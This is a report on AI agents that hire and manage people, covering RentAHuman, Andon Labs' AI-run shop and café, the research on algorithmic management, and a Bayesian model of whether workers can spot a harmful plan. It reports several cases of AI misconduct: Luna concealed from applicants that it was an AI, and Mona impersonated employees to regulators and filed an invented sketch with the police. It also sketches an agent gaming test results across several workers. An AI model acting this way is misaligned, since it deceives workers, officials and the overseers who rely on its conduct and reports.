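Later evidence mostly supports them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary from July, describes the agents as usually working for a company or developer. In October Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents". In YeckehZaare's data from May, 676 of the 779 listings were labeled "human", 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". The 72 came from only 20 display names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, and outsiders can't check them. The labels varied more than in February, when almost all were "human", but it isn't clear whether requesters had become more candid or the platform had changed how it fills in the field.

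The agent listings may also differ in the work they involve. About 75% of them required action in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human-labeled listings. This would fit agents mainly hiring people for things software can't do, but 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork, and there were so few requesters that one or two busy accounts could produce the whole difference. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a new study.

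In October, Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the platform, offered $70 for someone to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying "An AI hired me for this job". The sign was misleading because the person holding it was working for Weiler.

The critics are probably right that there is a person behind most listings, but that person may not be the one directing the worker. Liteplo's phrase covers both a person who types a listing and a person whose agent decides that it needs a photograph, writes the brief and picks the worker. In the second case, the person sets the goal and pays the bill, as an operator normally does, but the agent directs the worker. It would help the worker to have an operator who knows about the task and can be reached, but neither the login channel nor the label shows whether there is one.

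### The market at the end of 2026

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening and 776,000 sign-ups by July. By early December it was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. If these figures count the same thing, growth has nearly stopped. They are also a poor measure of how much work there is. More than half of the 779 listings in the May data had been cancelled.

The site still invites visitors to "Give your AI a body", but much of the homepage now seems to be for human customers. It offers to put a sign on a busy corner, find out which of several designs people prefer, test an app or collect data. Customers can choose a worker themselves or let an agent choose.

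Competitors have appeared, though few seem to attract much work from agents. Human Pages lets agents search for people by skill, location and equipment. RentHuman offers Russian-speaking workers and adds a 20% fee. Pay Humans offers experts for jobs such as legal review and medical analysis. When YeckehZaare searched in May, Human Pages had one listing and another site, GoHireHumans, had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

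RentAHuman's plans go beyond single errands. The start-up investor Y Combinator accepted the company in spring 2026, and its Y Combinator profile, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three. The profile describes collecting data for AI and robotics companies, including recordings of household chores that could help train robots. It also mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, where the company hopes to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from problems.

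## What happens when an AI agent manages employees?

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, opened two businesses whose staff report to AI managers. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Employees should find it easier than people hired for a single errand to see what a directing agent is trying to do, because they work for it for months, see much of the results of its decisions, and can compare notes with colleagues. The overall goal was also no secret in these businesses, since both agents had instructions to make a profit.

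### A shop, a café and their managers

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and it runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Customers pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, with a faster Google model for speech. The human staff greet customers and restock the shelves.

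Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and obtained permits. The baristas get their orders through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

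Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's staff, and it guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, says the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. These workers can therefore identify and contact the AI's operator, unlike many people who answer listings on RentAHuman.

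It is harder to establish how much Luna decides alone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent describes making dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input. It takes broken tools and strategic doubts to a "Board" of people. An SFGate reporter who visited in September thought people had to rubber-stamp everything, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Both accounts are weak evidence, because one is the agent's description of its own independence and the other is based on a single shopping trip. But some of the orders Luna and Mona placed are so odd that it is hard to believe anyone approved them first.

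### Hiring without saying who is hiring

Luna advertised the shop jobs on Indeed and interviewed the applicants by voice. According to RetailWire, the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and about half of the applicants got an offer. Some applicants were computer science students curious about the project, and Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience, as a sensible shop manager might.

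Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good candidates. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's launch post, lists this choice among the behaviour problems the experiment revealed.

This is probably the most telling episode in either trial. The goal was harmless, but the agent still withheld something important from people because telling them would have made the goal harder to reach. This was probably not a mistake, since Luna gave a reason for it. An applicant could have found out with one question, but only if they had thought to ask.

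Once people started work, Luna could watch them through the shop's cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes this as a direct harm to the workers' rights. An automated monitor wrote that assessment from news coverage, so it should not be treated as equivalent to an investigation. Many human managers also watch their shops through cameras. The difference may be that software can go through every image, while a human manager would soon get bored.

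### Mistakes that staff could see

In the best-known example, from the café's first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because fresh ones were going off. According to the lab's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff also set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases.

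Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. On some days there was far too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

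Luna made similar mistakes. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. (RetailWire reports instead that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day.) Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it.

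Workers caught these errors because they knew something that the agent didn't. They could see that the kitchen had no stove, for example, without knowing the wider plan. But they usually caught the errors late. Mona had already ordered the eggs by the time the baristas raised the problem, and the bad purchases on the shelf had already been paid for.

Workers had more control over orders they had to carry out in person. The clerk leaves the electrical cover where it is. He also told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that he doesn't always go when Luna sends him to look at something in the back room, since nobody would be left to watch the shop floor. In the delivery program, when one person refuses, the question goes to the next. But when only one clerk is on duty in the shop, a task he refuses doesn't get done, at least that afternoon.

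That control disappears when the job needs something only the agent can do. Two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. It took about two weeks of emails to complete the purchase.

### What they were not placed to judge

Some of the agents' worst conduct happened out of the workers' sight. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that within two weeks of the café's opening, Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit using an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. Employees can see a delivery of eggs arrive,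 but an email to the city leaves no trace in the café. Even the two employees whose names Mona used might have found out only if an official wrote back to them.

Here the people harmed were outsiders who had never agreed to take part in an experiment, which is Willison's main objection to it. They were also the people the staff could protect least.

False information about the outside world falls somewhere in between. Mona once warned a barista to expect a nonexistent event for 150 people, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the café. A barista might well doubt that so many people would come, but would need to see the booking or talk to the customer to be sure, and Mona handled the bookings.

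An employee also cannot easily judge pay alone. In April, the local news site SFist ran a headline about Luna paying female employees less, a gap that no employee could have discovered from their own payslip. With so few staff, a single generous offer could produce such a gap, so it need not reflect a general tendency.

The staff could see that the shop's strategy wasn't working. Screens in the shop display its sales to the dollar. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and too many candles. By September about $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and revenue was well below the cost of running the AI model. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that this worried him more than a colleague's dismissal did. But Luna picks the stock, so seeing the plan fail gave him no way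 to change it.

### The August dismissal

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which the company believed was a first for an AI boss. TIME published the exclusive, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), and other coverage was more sensational, such as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The conversation logs show a slower process than these headlines suggest, with people doing a good deal of the work.

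Luna had written an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker. It said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and that further lateness would mean dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises The Decoder's report.

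Besides being late, the worker bought snacks with the company card after Luna had approved the purchase and then withdrawn approval. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes another time when Luna told the worker to "STOP" because leaving would have left the shop unattended. The worker left anyway. The worker's colleague also ignores orders, but does so to keep the floor staffed. A manager with no physical presence has the same difficulty stopping either of them.

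For months, Luna responded with warnings and extra training. The Next Web, Pirate Wires and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* report that the decision then went roughly as follows.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Asked Luna to find its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit | Andon Labs |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
| Pointed out that the worker had already had warnings, and prompted Luna further | Andon Labs |
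| Recommended dismissal, and advised that a person should hold the conversation | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | Andon Labs |

Luna did reach the decision, but only in a narrow sense. The lab is fairly open about this, and its post describes the case as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". It is less clear why Luna changed its decision from a warning to dismissal. Luna may have worked out what the person asking wanted to hear. It may also have applied its own rule correctly, since the rule prescribes dismissal for someone who keeps arriving late after a warning, and Luna had just learned that there had been warnings. Both explanations fit the published sequence.

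The review was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it was not an independent check on the agent's judgement. The lab could have refused the dismissal, and as the legal employer it had good reason to be careful. But before approving it, the lab had itself raised the subject, supplied the missing facts and asked the agent again after its first answer, which was reasonable for an employer with an unreliable manager.

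Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, which is hard to dispute on these facts. The leniency was also bad for the worker. Someone whose manager says nothing about 11 late arrivals could reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies, and then lose the job when somebody else reminds the manager of it. Luna was much quicker to fill the vacancy, and recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had already missed an interview.

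OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another machine-written entry, wrongly describes the dismissal as "Leading to Financial Losses". The shop had already been losing money since spring, mostly because of candles and computing bills.

### Working for Luna

The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". He was not upset about the dismissal because he had found the other person unreliable and strange to work with. The clerk in the *IEEE Spectrum* interview called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but he also said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI keeping a checklist.

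Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, however, reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires, so two cheerful interviews and one harsh phrase are not enough to show what working for an AI is generally like.

The job is also unusually secure. The lab guarantees the pay and reviews any dismissal, so ignoring Luna carries little risk. An employee without those protections might well check the back room. Reporters visit often, too, and few retail workers with a complaint about their manager could expect the national press to take an interest. Andon Market's homepage advertises its coverage in *The New York Times* and on NBC News, and Barmann suspects that the shop exists mainly to market the startup.

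No one at either business had to decide whether the overall goal was acceptable, since there is nothing wrong with selling candles at a profit. The trials are good evidence that employees notice and resist foolish instructions, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the same people would recognise a sensible-looking instruction that served a bad goal.

### Autumn 2026

In September, Andon Labs began offering other businesses Pion, the software behind its trials. Pion gives agents access to email, phone, banking and a web browser so that they can run a company. It is a research preview with a waiting list. The laundromat experiment that RentAHuman has described would be another case of an agent running a business on site. InternetUA reported that the café was still open in early November, although the article repeats sales figures from May.

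The model behind Luna has changed since launch. TechFeed says it was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, though The Next Web still named the launch model. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by 2 December the screen on the shop's counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". A button on the same screen showed $26,247.21, with no indication of whether this was the money left, the sales so far or something else.

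Changing the model matters to staff because employees learn a manager's weaknesses over months, such as which orders it will forget and which they can safely ignore. Luna's staff still have a manager with the same name and telephone, but the lab has replaced the underlying model at least once since April. A newer model may remember its handbook without a reminder. It may also make fewer obvious mistakes, such as confusing a cover with a coaster, which would give staff less warning that its judgement can go wrong.

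Pion's customers will have to decide how closely to watch their agents. Andon Labs reads the logs because studying agents is its business. An ordinary shop owner who hands management to an agent to save time has much less reason to read them. If the agent sends an email in an employee's name, the owner may not find out until the city calls.

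## What control do workers keep when software manages them?

Software was managing people long before AI agents ran shops. Ride-hailing companies, delivery services and warehouses use it to assign, monitor and rate work, set pay and dismiss people, a practice known as algorithmic management. Most of this software does things like match a passenger with a nearby car or work out how long someone took to find a box, without planning anything. But it still directs workers, and many of them have no human manager to ask. Researchers have studied these workers for more than a decade, so the evidence about what control they keep is much better than the evidence about people who work for AI agents.

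The practice has spread well beyond gig work. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. It found that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than a quarter of managers said they could not easily follow the tools' logic, and workers presumably find it harder still. But the survey counted firms that used even one tool, so it does not show how many people take most of their instructions from software.

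### Six ways to manage people with software

Employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of several hundred studies and reports, describes two ways employers use software for each.

| Purpose | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restricting what workers can see or do | The freelance marketplace Upwork shows a warning when someone types a word such as "Skype" or "email" into the chat, to keep business on the site |
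| Direct | Recommending what to do | Crisis Text Line, a counselling charity, moves messages containing "ibuprofen" up the queue, because the word predicts an emergency better than "suicide" does |
| Evaluate | Recording what workers do | Handheld scanners in a warehouse log lateness and fruitless searches, and a manager gets an alert if a worker's score stays low |
| Evaluate | Rating workers | A company gives each contractor a single "kharma" score, and those with higher scores get better access to projects |
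| Discipline | Replacing workers | Upwork closes the accounts of freelancers who keep sending proposals but win no work |
| Discipline | Rewarding workers | A sales company turns its deals into a basketball game, with cold calls as "jump shots" |

Workers are not always free to ignore software's recommendations. At a telecommunications company, software told salespeople which customers to approach but not why. The salespeople worked on commission and often thought the software had picked the wrong customers, so they only pretended to follow it. The company eventually fired many of them.

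Most of these methods have older equivalents. An assembly line also sets the pace of work, and a rulebook also prescribes punishments. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software can be more intrusive, faster and harder to understand, and that it can remove the human manager altogether. Under a rulebook, a worker could at least ask a supervisor for an exception. Employers may also play down their part in designing and adjusting the software, which leaves workers unsure whom to blame.

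Workers can lose much of their control when they don't know how they are rated. The review describes research by Rahman on a marketplace for skilled freelancers that replaced a star rating everyone understood with a secret formula. Platforms do this to stop people from inflating their scores. But the freelancers no longer knew what counted, and they depended on the score so much that one called it "our billboard". Rahman found that freelancers asked clients to promise a high rating before they signed a contract, and offered to work for free if something went wrong. Freelancers who will give up a fee to protect their score are unlikely to risk it by asking a client awkward questions.

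### Turning down a ride

Uber and Lyft drivers are formally free to refuse a ride. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) examined how this worked in practice, using interviews with 21 drivers in 13 American cities, interviews with 12 passengers, and 128 posts from drivers' forums. Drivers had 15 seconds to accept a request and could refuse it only by letting the time run out. Each refusal lowered the driver's acceptance rate, and a low rate could lead to a review or to deactivation (suspension or removal from the app).

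Refusing a ride for a good reason counted against a driver as much as ignoring a request out of laziness. Some women refused rides at night to men without a photograph, and some drivers avoided passengers whom others had reported for bad behaviour. Drivers sometimes emailed the company to explain but often got no reply. A driver who refused a ride because it looked like part of a crime would presumably have received the same penalty.

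Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed Uber drivers for nine months, collecting about 1,350 items from five online forums and interviewing seven drivers. They found that Uber did not show the destination or the fare until the driver had accepted the ride. One driver complained of travelling 15 minutes to take somebody half a mile. Drivers who cancelled too many rides after accepting them could be deactivated. Hiding the destination may well have stopped drivers from refusing to serve certain neighbourhoods, but it also made them decide before they knew whether a trip was worth taking.

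Both studies drew on forums, and Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that people with strong opinions or bad experiences are more likely to post there. The studies are therefore better evidence of what can happen to a driver than of how often it happens.

Drivers accepted inconvenient rides more readily when they could see a reason for them. One went 17 miles to collect a passenger because so few others were working that he really was the closest. Another refused a pickup more than ten minutes away because three other drivers seemed to be almost next to the passenger. The request didn't show where the other cars were, but this driver knew, and so noticed that the assignment looked wrong. The driver blamed a GPS error. However, the software also took account of ratings and how long each driver had been logged in, so there may have been a good reason for the assignment. A worker who notices something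 odd may have no way to find out what it means.

### Workarounds and exits

Drivers were often better at avoiding unwanted requests than at refusing them. One had learned that Lyft sent drivers requests from a wider area the longer they waited, so he kept switching the app off and on at traffic lights. Others who wanted to rest without losing an hourly bonus parked among other drivers, who would get the requests instead. Drivers who didn't know these tricks had to make unprofitable trips or lower their acceptance rate.

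Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used forum posts and interviews with Uber drivers to identify tactics drivers use to keep some control, which they call guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. Guessing is a weak point because a workaround depends on understanding the software correctly, and the company can change the software without telling anyone.

Some of the freedom drivers keep also suits the company. Lindsey Cameron, who studies ride-hailing work, described in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton the small choices drivers make, such as moving to a busier area or declining several rides in a row to try to push prices up. These choices can give drivers a sense of control and also keep them online, which is one of the company's main aims. Food delivery is similar. For *The App as a Boss*, Ivanova, Bronowicka and colleagues interviewed riders at Deliveroo, who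 were self-employed, and at Foodora, who were employees. Both groups had considerable freedom over when and where they worked and which route they took, but this gave them no say over what they delivered.

A dissatisfied worker can also leave, and many do. By Uber's figures, just over half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. In the same period, the company recruited so fast that its American workforce grew from 160,000 drivers in 2014 to 400,000 in 2015. Drivers who left got out of work they disliked, but they lost the income, and the company could easily replace them. Freelancers who leave a marketplace may also lose the ratings they spent years building.

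### Rating the requester

On Mechanical Turk, a requester who rejects a piece of work can keep it without paying. Requesters can see how often other requesters have accepted a worker's submissions, but in 2010 workers could not see how often a requester rejected submissions. This imbalance contributed to many of the problems that Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) describe in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*. Workers complained of requesters who took their work without paying, of tasks with impossible time limits, and of broken tasks that damaged the worker's record instead of the requester's. One worker wanted a way to return a task as defective.

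In 2008, Silberman, Irani and Ross built a partial remedy called Turkopticon. This Firefox extension adds workers' reviews of requesters to the site's list of tasks, so that workers can check them before accepting a task. Workers score each requester for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, and can add comments. By 2010, they had written more than 7,000 reviews of more than 3,000 requesters.

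Turkopticon let workers who had never met warn one another about requesters without Amazon's help. But it could not force requesters to pay, and only a small share of Mechanical Turk's workers used it. Its four scores reflect what its designers thought workers most needed to know. A requester collecting material for a fraud could have earned top marks on all four by answering questions politely and paying well and on time. A worker could have warned others in the comments, but only after recognizing the fraud.

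### A crowd that talks

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Suri and colleagues (2016) found that many crowd workers worked together out of sight of the requesters who posted the tasks. Researchers who designed workflows for Mechanical Turk had usually treated workers as strangers who would never compare answers. The team collected 1,364 surveys from workers in India and the United States on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and a similar one owned by Microsoft, and interviewed 118 workers in India.

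They also posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid 25 cents for marking one's location on a map, then asked people how they had found it. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through online forums and 36.0% from searching the site. During the busiest periods, more than half came through forums. The task took less than a minute and paid unusually well, so workers had more reason than usual to tell others about it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these workers are isolated from one another.

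The interviews give examples of this. Fareed, a worker in Hyderabad, belonged to a group of friends who alerted each other to good tasks by ringing and hanging up before the call connected, which cost nothing. A married couple in Chandigarh swapped tasks so that one did the language work and the other the visual work. A requester who thought they had divided a job between two strangers might therefore have given both halves to the same household. Joseph, a student who could not get an account approved, used one belonging to a man he had found on Facebook and gave him 20% of the earnings.

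Cooperation also took effort and money. Fareed's friends had to keep watch at all hours. Another group of friends in Hyderabad, who lived near each other, paid for separate internet connections because they feared that sharing one would get their accounts suspended. The platforms did not clearly explain what led to suspension, so the friends could not tell whether this was necessary.

In the survey, only about 10% of people said they asked a forum or someone they knew when they didn't understand a task's instructions.

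Forums were most useful when another worker knew the answer. Lee and colleagues describe a driver with a rating of 4.63 who asked how to improve it and got about 50 comments within two hours, many of them practical. But when drivers asked why the app had sent them across the city, they mostly got sympathy and jokes, because nobody outside the company knew. Workers would probably find it just as hard to learn the purpose of a piece of work from a forum, unless together they knew enough of the plan to work it out.

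### Complaining and going public

Drivers who complained to Uber usually got an email from a support agent who had no power to change anything. According to Rosenblat and Stark, the replies were often so generic that drivers called the agents "Uber's robots", and some wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages, hoping a person with authority would read them.

A complaint could succeed if the driver had evidence. Larry, who drove near Austin, found that Uber had cut his pay for a trip roughly in half after the passenger claimed he had taken an inefficient route. He sent in footage from his dashboard camera, which showed the passenger giving him directions turn by turn, and the company restored the money. Employees at a warehouse that Kellogg and colleagues mention could not have recorded such evidence, because they could not take personal devices onto the floor.

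Workers have also taken their complaints to the public and the courts. Tech Brew (2020) reported that shoppers for the delivery company Shipt were campaigning to bring back an older pay formula, which had let them check their own pay. Drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola had gone to court in the Netherlands over a "fraud probability score" that could affect their earnings. Drivers in several countries have gone on strike against Uber.

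One of the clearest successes came through a traditional union, which got the parcel company UPS to agree not to track drivers without telling them, and not to discipline them on the basis of tracking data alone. Few gig workers have a union that could negotiate such a rule, and an errand for an AI agent may be over before anyone has time to organise.

### What workers wanted to change

Almost all these efforts were about pay, safety or fair treatment. Drivers avoided unprofitable trips and dangerous passengers, freelancers protected their ratings, and crowd workers looked for requesters who paid. Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues later studied Uber drivers in *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (2021), which also drew on interviews with executives and engineers. The study found tensions over how drivers do the work, what they get for it and whether they belong to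 the organisation, but none over whether the work should be done at all.

Workers sometimes avoided harmful jobs to protect themselves. An administrator of the forum Turker Nation told members not to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and to avoid anything that asked for personal information. Solving CAPTCHAs for a stranger may help a spammer, but the discussion that followed was about the risks to workers, such as malicious software, the sale of their personal data and unpaid work. The advice would also have protected some outsiders, but only from schemes that were bad for workers too.

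The clearest exceptions in the research are people with professional standards of their own. Some courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Kellogg and colleagues report that legal professionals ignored the scores, manipulated the information they entered, or openly criticised the tools as "crude". They had training, status and a duty to someone other than the software's owner, and they could see the defendant. Even so, the best-known public challenge came from outside the courts. ProPublica journalists analysed more than 10,000 defendants' files from one Florida county and argued that the software was biased against Black people, though its maker and several academics disputed ProPublica's measure of fairness. A judge might doubt an individual score, but could hardly have found a pattern across thousands of cases by seeing one defendant at a time.

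Other workers may still care what their work is for. A ride-hailing driver knows the job is to take a passenger somewhere, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. The researchers also mostly asked about assignments, pay and ratings, so they might have missed other objections. The evidence does show that workers' powers were most effective when they could judge the problem from their own experience. Larry knew which route he had taken. A crowd worker knows whether the money has arrived, but can't tell from the payment whether the overall goal is wrong.

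Kellogg and colleagues cite a suggestion by Beunza that people who think an algorithm treats them unfairly may become more willing to act unethically. If so, poor treatment might make workers less inclined to object to the purpose of their work, as well as distracting them from it. This is a hypothesis about workplaces in general, not a finding about gig workers.

### When the manager can plan

Much of this also applies to a person who runs errands for an AI agent. If one worker refuses to answer the question about the side gate, it goes to another, just as a ride that one driver refuses goes to the next. The worker who refuses bears any lost fee or drop in rating. Workers can also choose how to get to the gate, but that choice doesn't affect what their answer is used for.

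An agent's workers may find it harder than Uber drivers did to learn how their manager works. Thousands of drivers took many similar rides under the same basic rules, so they could find patterns and share them. An agent's workers may each get a different brief and never work for it again, so they have fewer patterns to find. Reviews like those on Turkopticon also depend on recognising the requester, which is hard when an account can change its display name, as one did on RentAHuman. Drivers also knew which company to sue or strike against, but someone working through a marketplace may not.

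An agent can also respond to workarounds. The driver at the traffic lights relied on the app's rule staying the same, and Lyft would have had to rewrite its software to stop him. An agent might notice that a worker kept avoiding certain jobs and offer more money, change the wording or hire someone else. Current agents don't always manage this, as the clerk at Andon Market found, but a more capable one might.

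Because workers can talk to an agent, it could treat refusals more fairly. It could accept that a woman had refused a passenger for her own safety and not count the refusal against her, which the ride-hailing apps did not do. It could also explain why it chose a particular person for a job. Lee and colleagues recommend such explanations, partly because drivers who understood an assignment would be less likely to refuse it. But a false explanation could prevent refusals just as well. The driver who refused the distant pickup might have gone if the app had told them that the three nearer drivers were about to log off, whether or not it was true.

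## How much can one piece reveal about the overall goal?

A worker directed by an AI agent may notice something odd in a brief without knowing what it means. An odd brief is evidence of a harmful overall goal, whether from a malicious operator or a misaligned agent, only if briefs like it are more common in harmful plans than in harmless ones. A demand for secrecy probably meets this condition, since honest plans seldom need one. A request to photograph a house is weak evidence, because estate agents, insurers and burglars all want such photographs.

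Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. It is simplest in terms of odds:

```
odds of a bad plan, after seeing the piece
    = odds of a bad plan, before seeing it
      × (chance of such a piece in a bad plan
         ÷ chance of such a piece in a good plan)
```

Odds of 1 to 99 mean one bad plan for every 99 good ones, which is a chance of 1%. The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 5, the piece multiplies the odds of a bad plan by five. If it is 1, the worker learns nothing from the piece, and if it is below 1, the piece is mildly reassuring. Almost any piece would fit a bad plan, including the question about the side gate, so asking only whether a piece fits one is an easy mistake.

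### One suspicious piece

Suppose one plan in 100 is bad, and 10% of the pieces in bad plans look suspicious, compared with 2% of those in good plans. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

A piece from a bad plan is five times as likely to look suspicious as a piece from a good plan (10% against 2%), so the likelihood ratio is 5. Seeing a suspicious piece therefore raises the odds of a bad plan from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 4.8%. Suppose 10,000 workers each receive one piece from a different plan. Of the 100 working on bad plans, 10 see something suspicious, and of the 9,900 working on good plans, 198 do. So 10 of the 208 workers who see something suspicious are working on bad plans, which is again about 4.8%.

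A worker whose piece looks ordinary should only slightly lower their estimate of the chance that the plan is bad. Ordinary pieces make up 90% of bad plans and 98% of good ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.92 and the chance falls from 1% to about 0.9%.

The result depends heavily on how common bad plans are to begin with. On a marketplace where one plan in ten was bad, the same suspicious piece would raise the chance that the plan is bad to 36%. Workers rarely know how common bad plans are on their marketplace. Even so, a worker who thinks the chance is 5% has good reason to ask a question if asking is easy, and may have good reason to refuse if the possible harm is serious.

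### Twenty workers compare notes

Now suppose that 20 workers on the same plan tell one another what they saw. They can multiply their likelihood ratios if the pieces are independent, meaning that, for a given type of plan, one suspicious piece doesn't make another more likely. Three suspicious pieces and 17 ordinary ones give 5 × 5 × 5 × 0.92¹⁷, or about 29 using the unrounded ratio. The odds become roughly 29 to 99, a chance of about 23%.

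| Suspicious pieces out of 20 | Chance that the plan is bad | How often a bad plan produces at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 88% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |
| 3 | 23% | 32% |
| 4 | 62% | 13% |
| 5 | 90% | 4% |

If one piece in 20 is suspicious, the chance that the plan is bad barely changes, because the 19 ordinary pieces offset it. Five suspicious pieces would convince most people, but a bad plan produces that many only about one time in 25, and three or more only about a third of the time. So pooling can give workers strong evidence, but most bad plans in this example would go undetected even if all 20 workers pooled what they saw.

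Assuming that the pieces are independent can overstate how much they reveal. If three briefs sound secretive because they share one clumsy template, they count as only one piece of evidence. The workers also need to hear about the ordinary pieces. On a forum, people with worrying briefs are more likely to post than people with dull ones, and the significance of three worrying posts depends on how many people worked on the plan. With these numbers, a good plan involving 150 people would produce about three suspicious pieces by chance, and a bad one about 15.

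### When every piece looks ordinary

In the limiting case, every piece looks equally ordinary under both kinds of plan. Each likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and so is the product of any number of them. The chance of a bad plan stays at 1% no matter how many workers report that their piece looked fine.

The pieces may still reveal the plan when combined. Suppose a landlord's agent has to get the smoke alarms in ten flats tested. The agent's goal is to record ten passes, not to ensure that ten alarms work, so it sends ten workers to the same flat, where it knows the alarm works. Each worker gets a flat number and instructions to press the button and report the result, as they would in an honest plan. Any two workers who compared flat numbers would see that something was wrong, but they might not know what, since a software error could produce the same ten briefs. The multiplication fails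 here because the pieces are not independent, and all the evidence is in how they relate to one another.

*Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) describes how crowd workers might similarly piece together a requester's private information from tasks that each reveal very little, which it calls reconstruction. A ZIP code, gender or date of birth alone reveals almost nothing about who someone is, but according to an estimate from 2000, the three together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. For example, a ZIP code with 10,000 residents has about 5,000 of each gender. Their dates of birth are spread over some 30,000 days, so most residents share theirs with no one else of their gender there.

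The risk from reconstruction grows faster than the number of pieces. Sometimes each new piece makes the earlier ones more revealing, as with words from a private document. In other cases the risk appears only when the last piece arrives, as with partial pictures of a credit card number. Outside information can also supply the missing pieces. Lasecki and colleagues mention Massachusetts medical records that seemed anonymous until someone joined them to another database.

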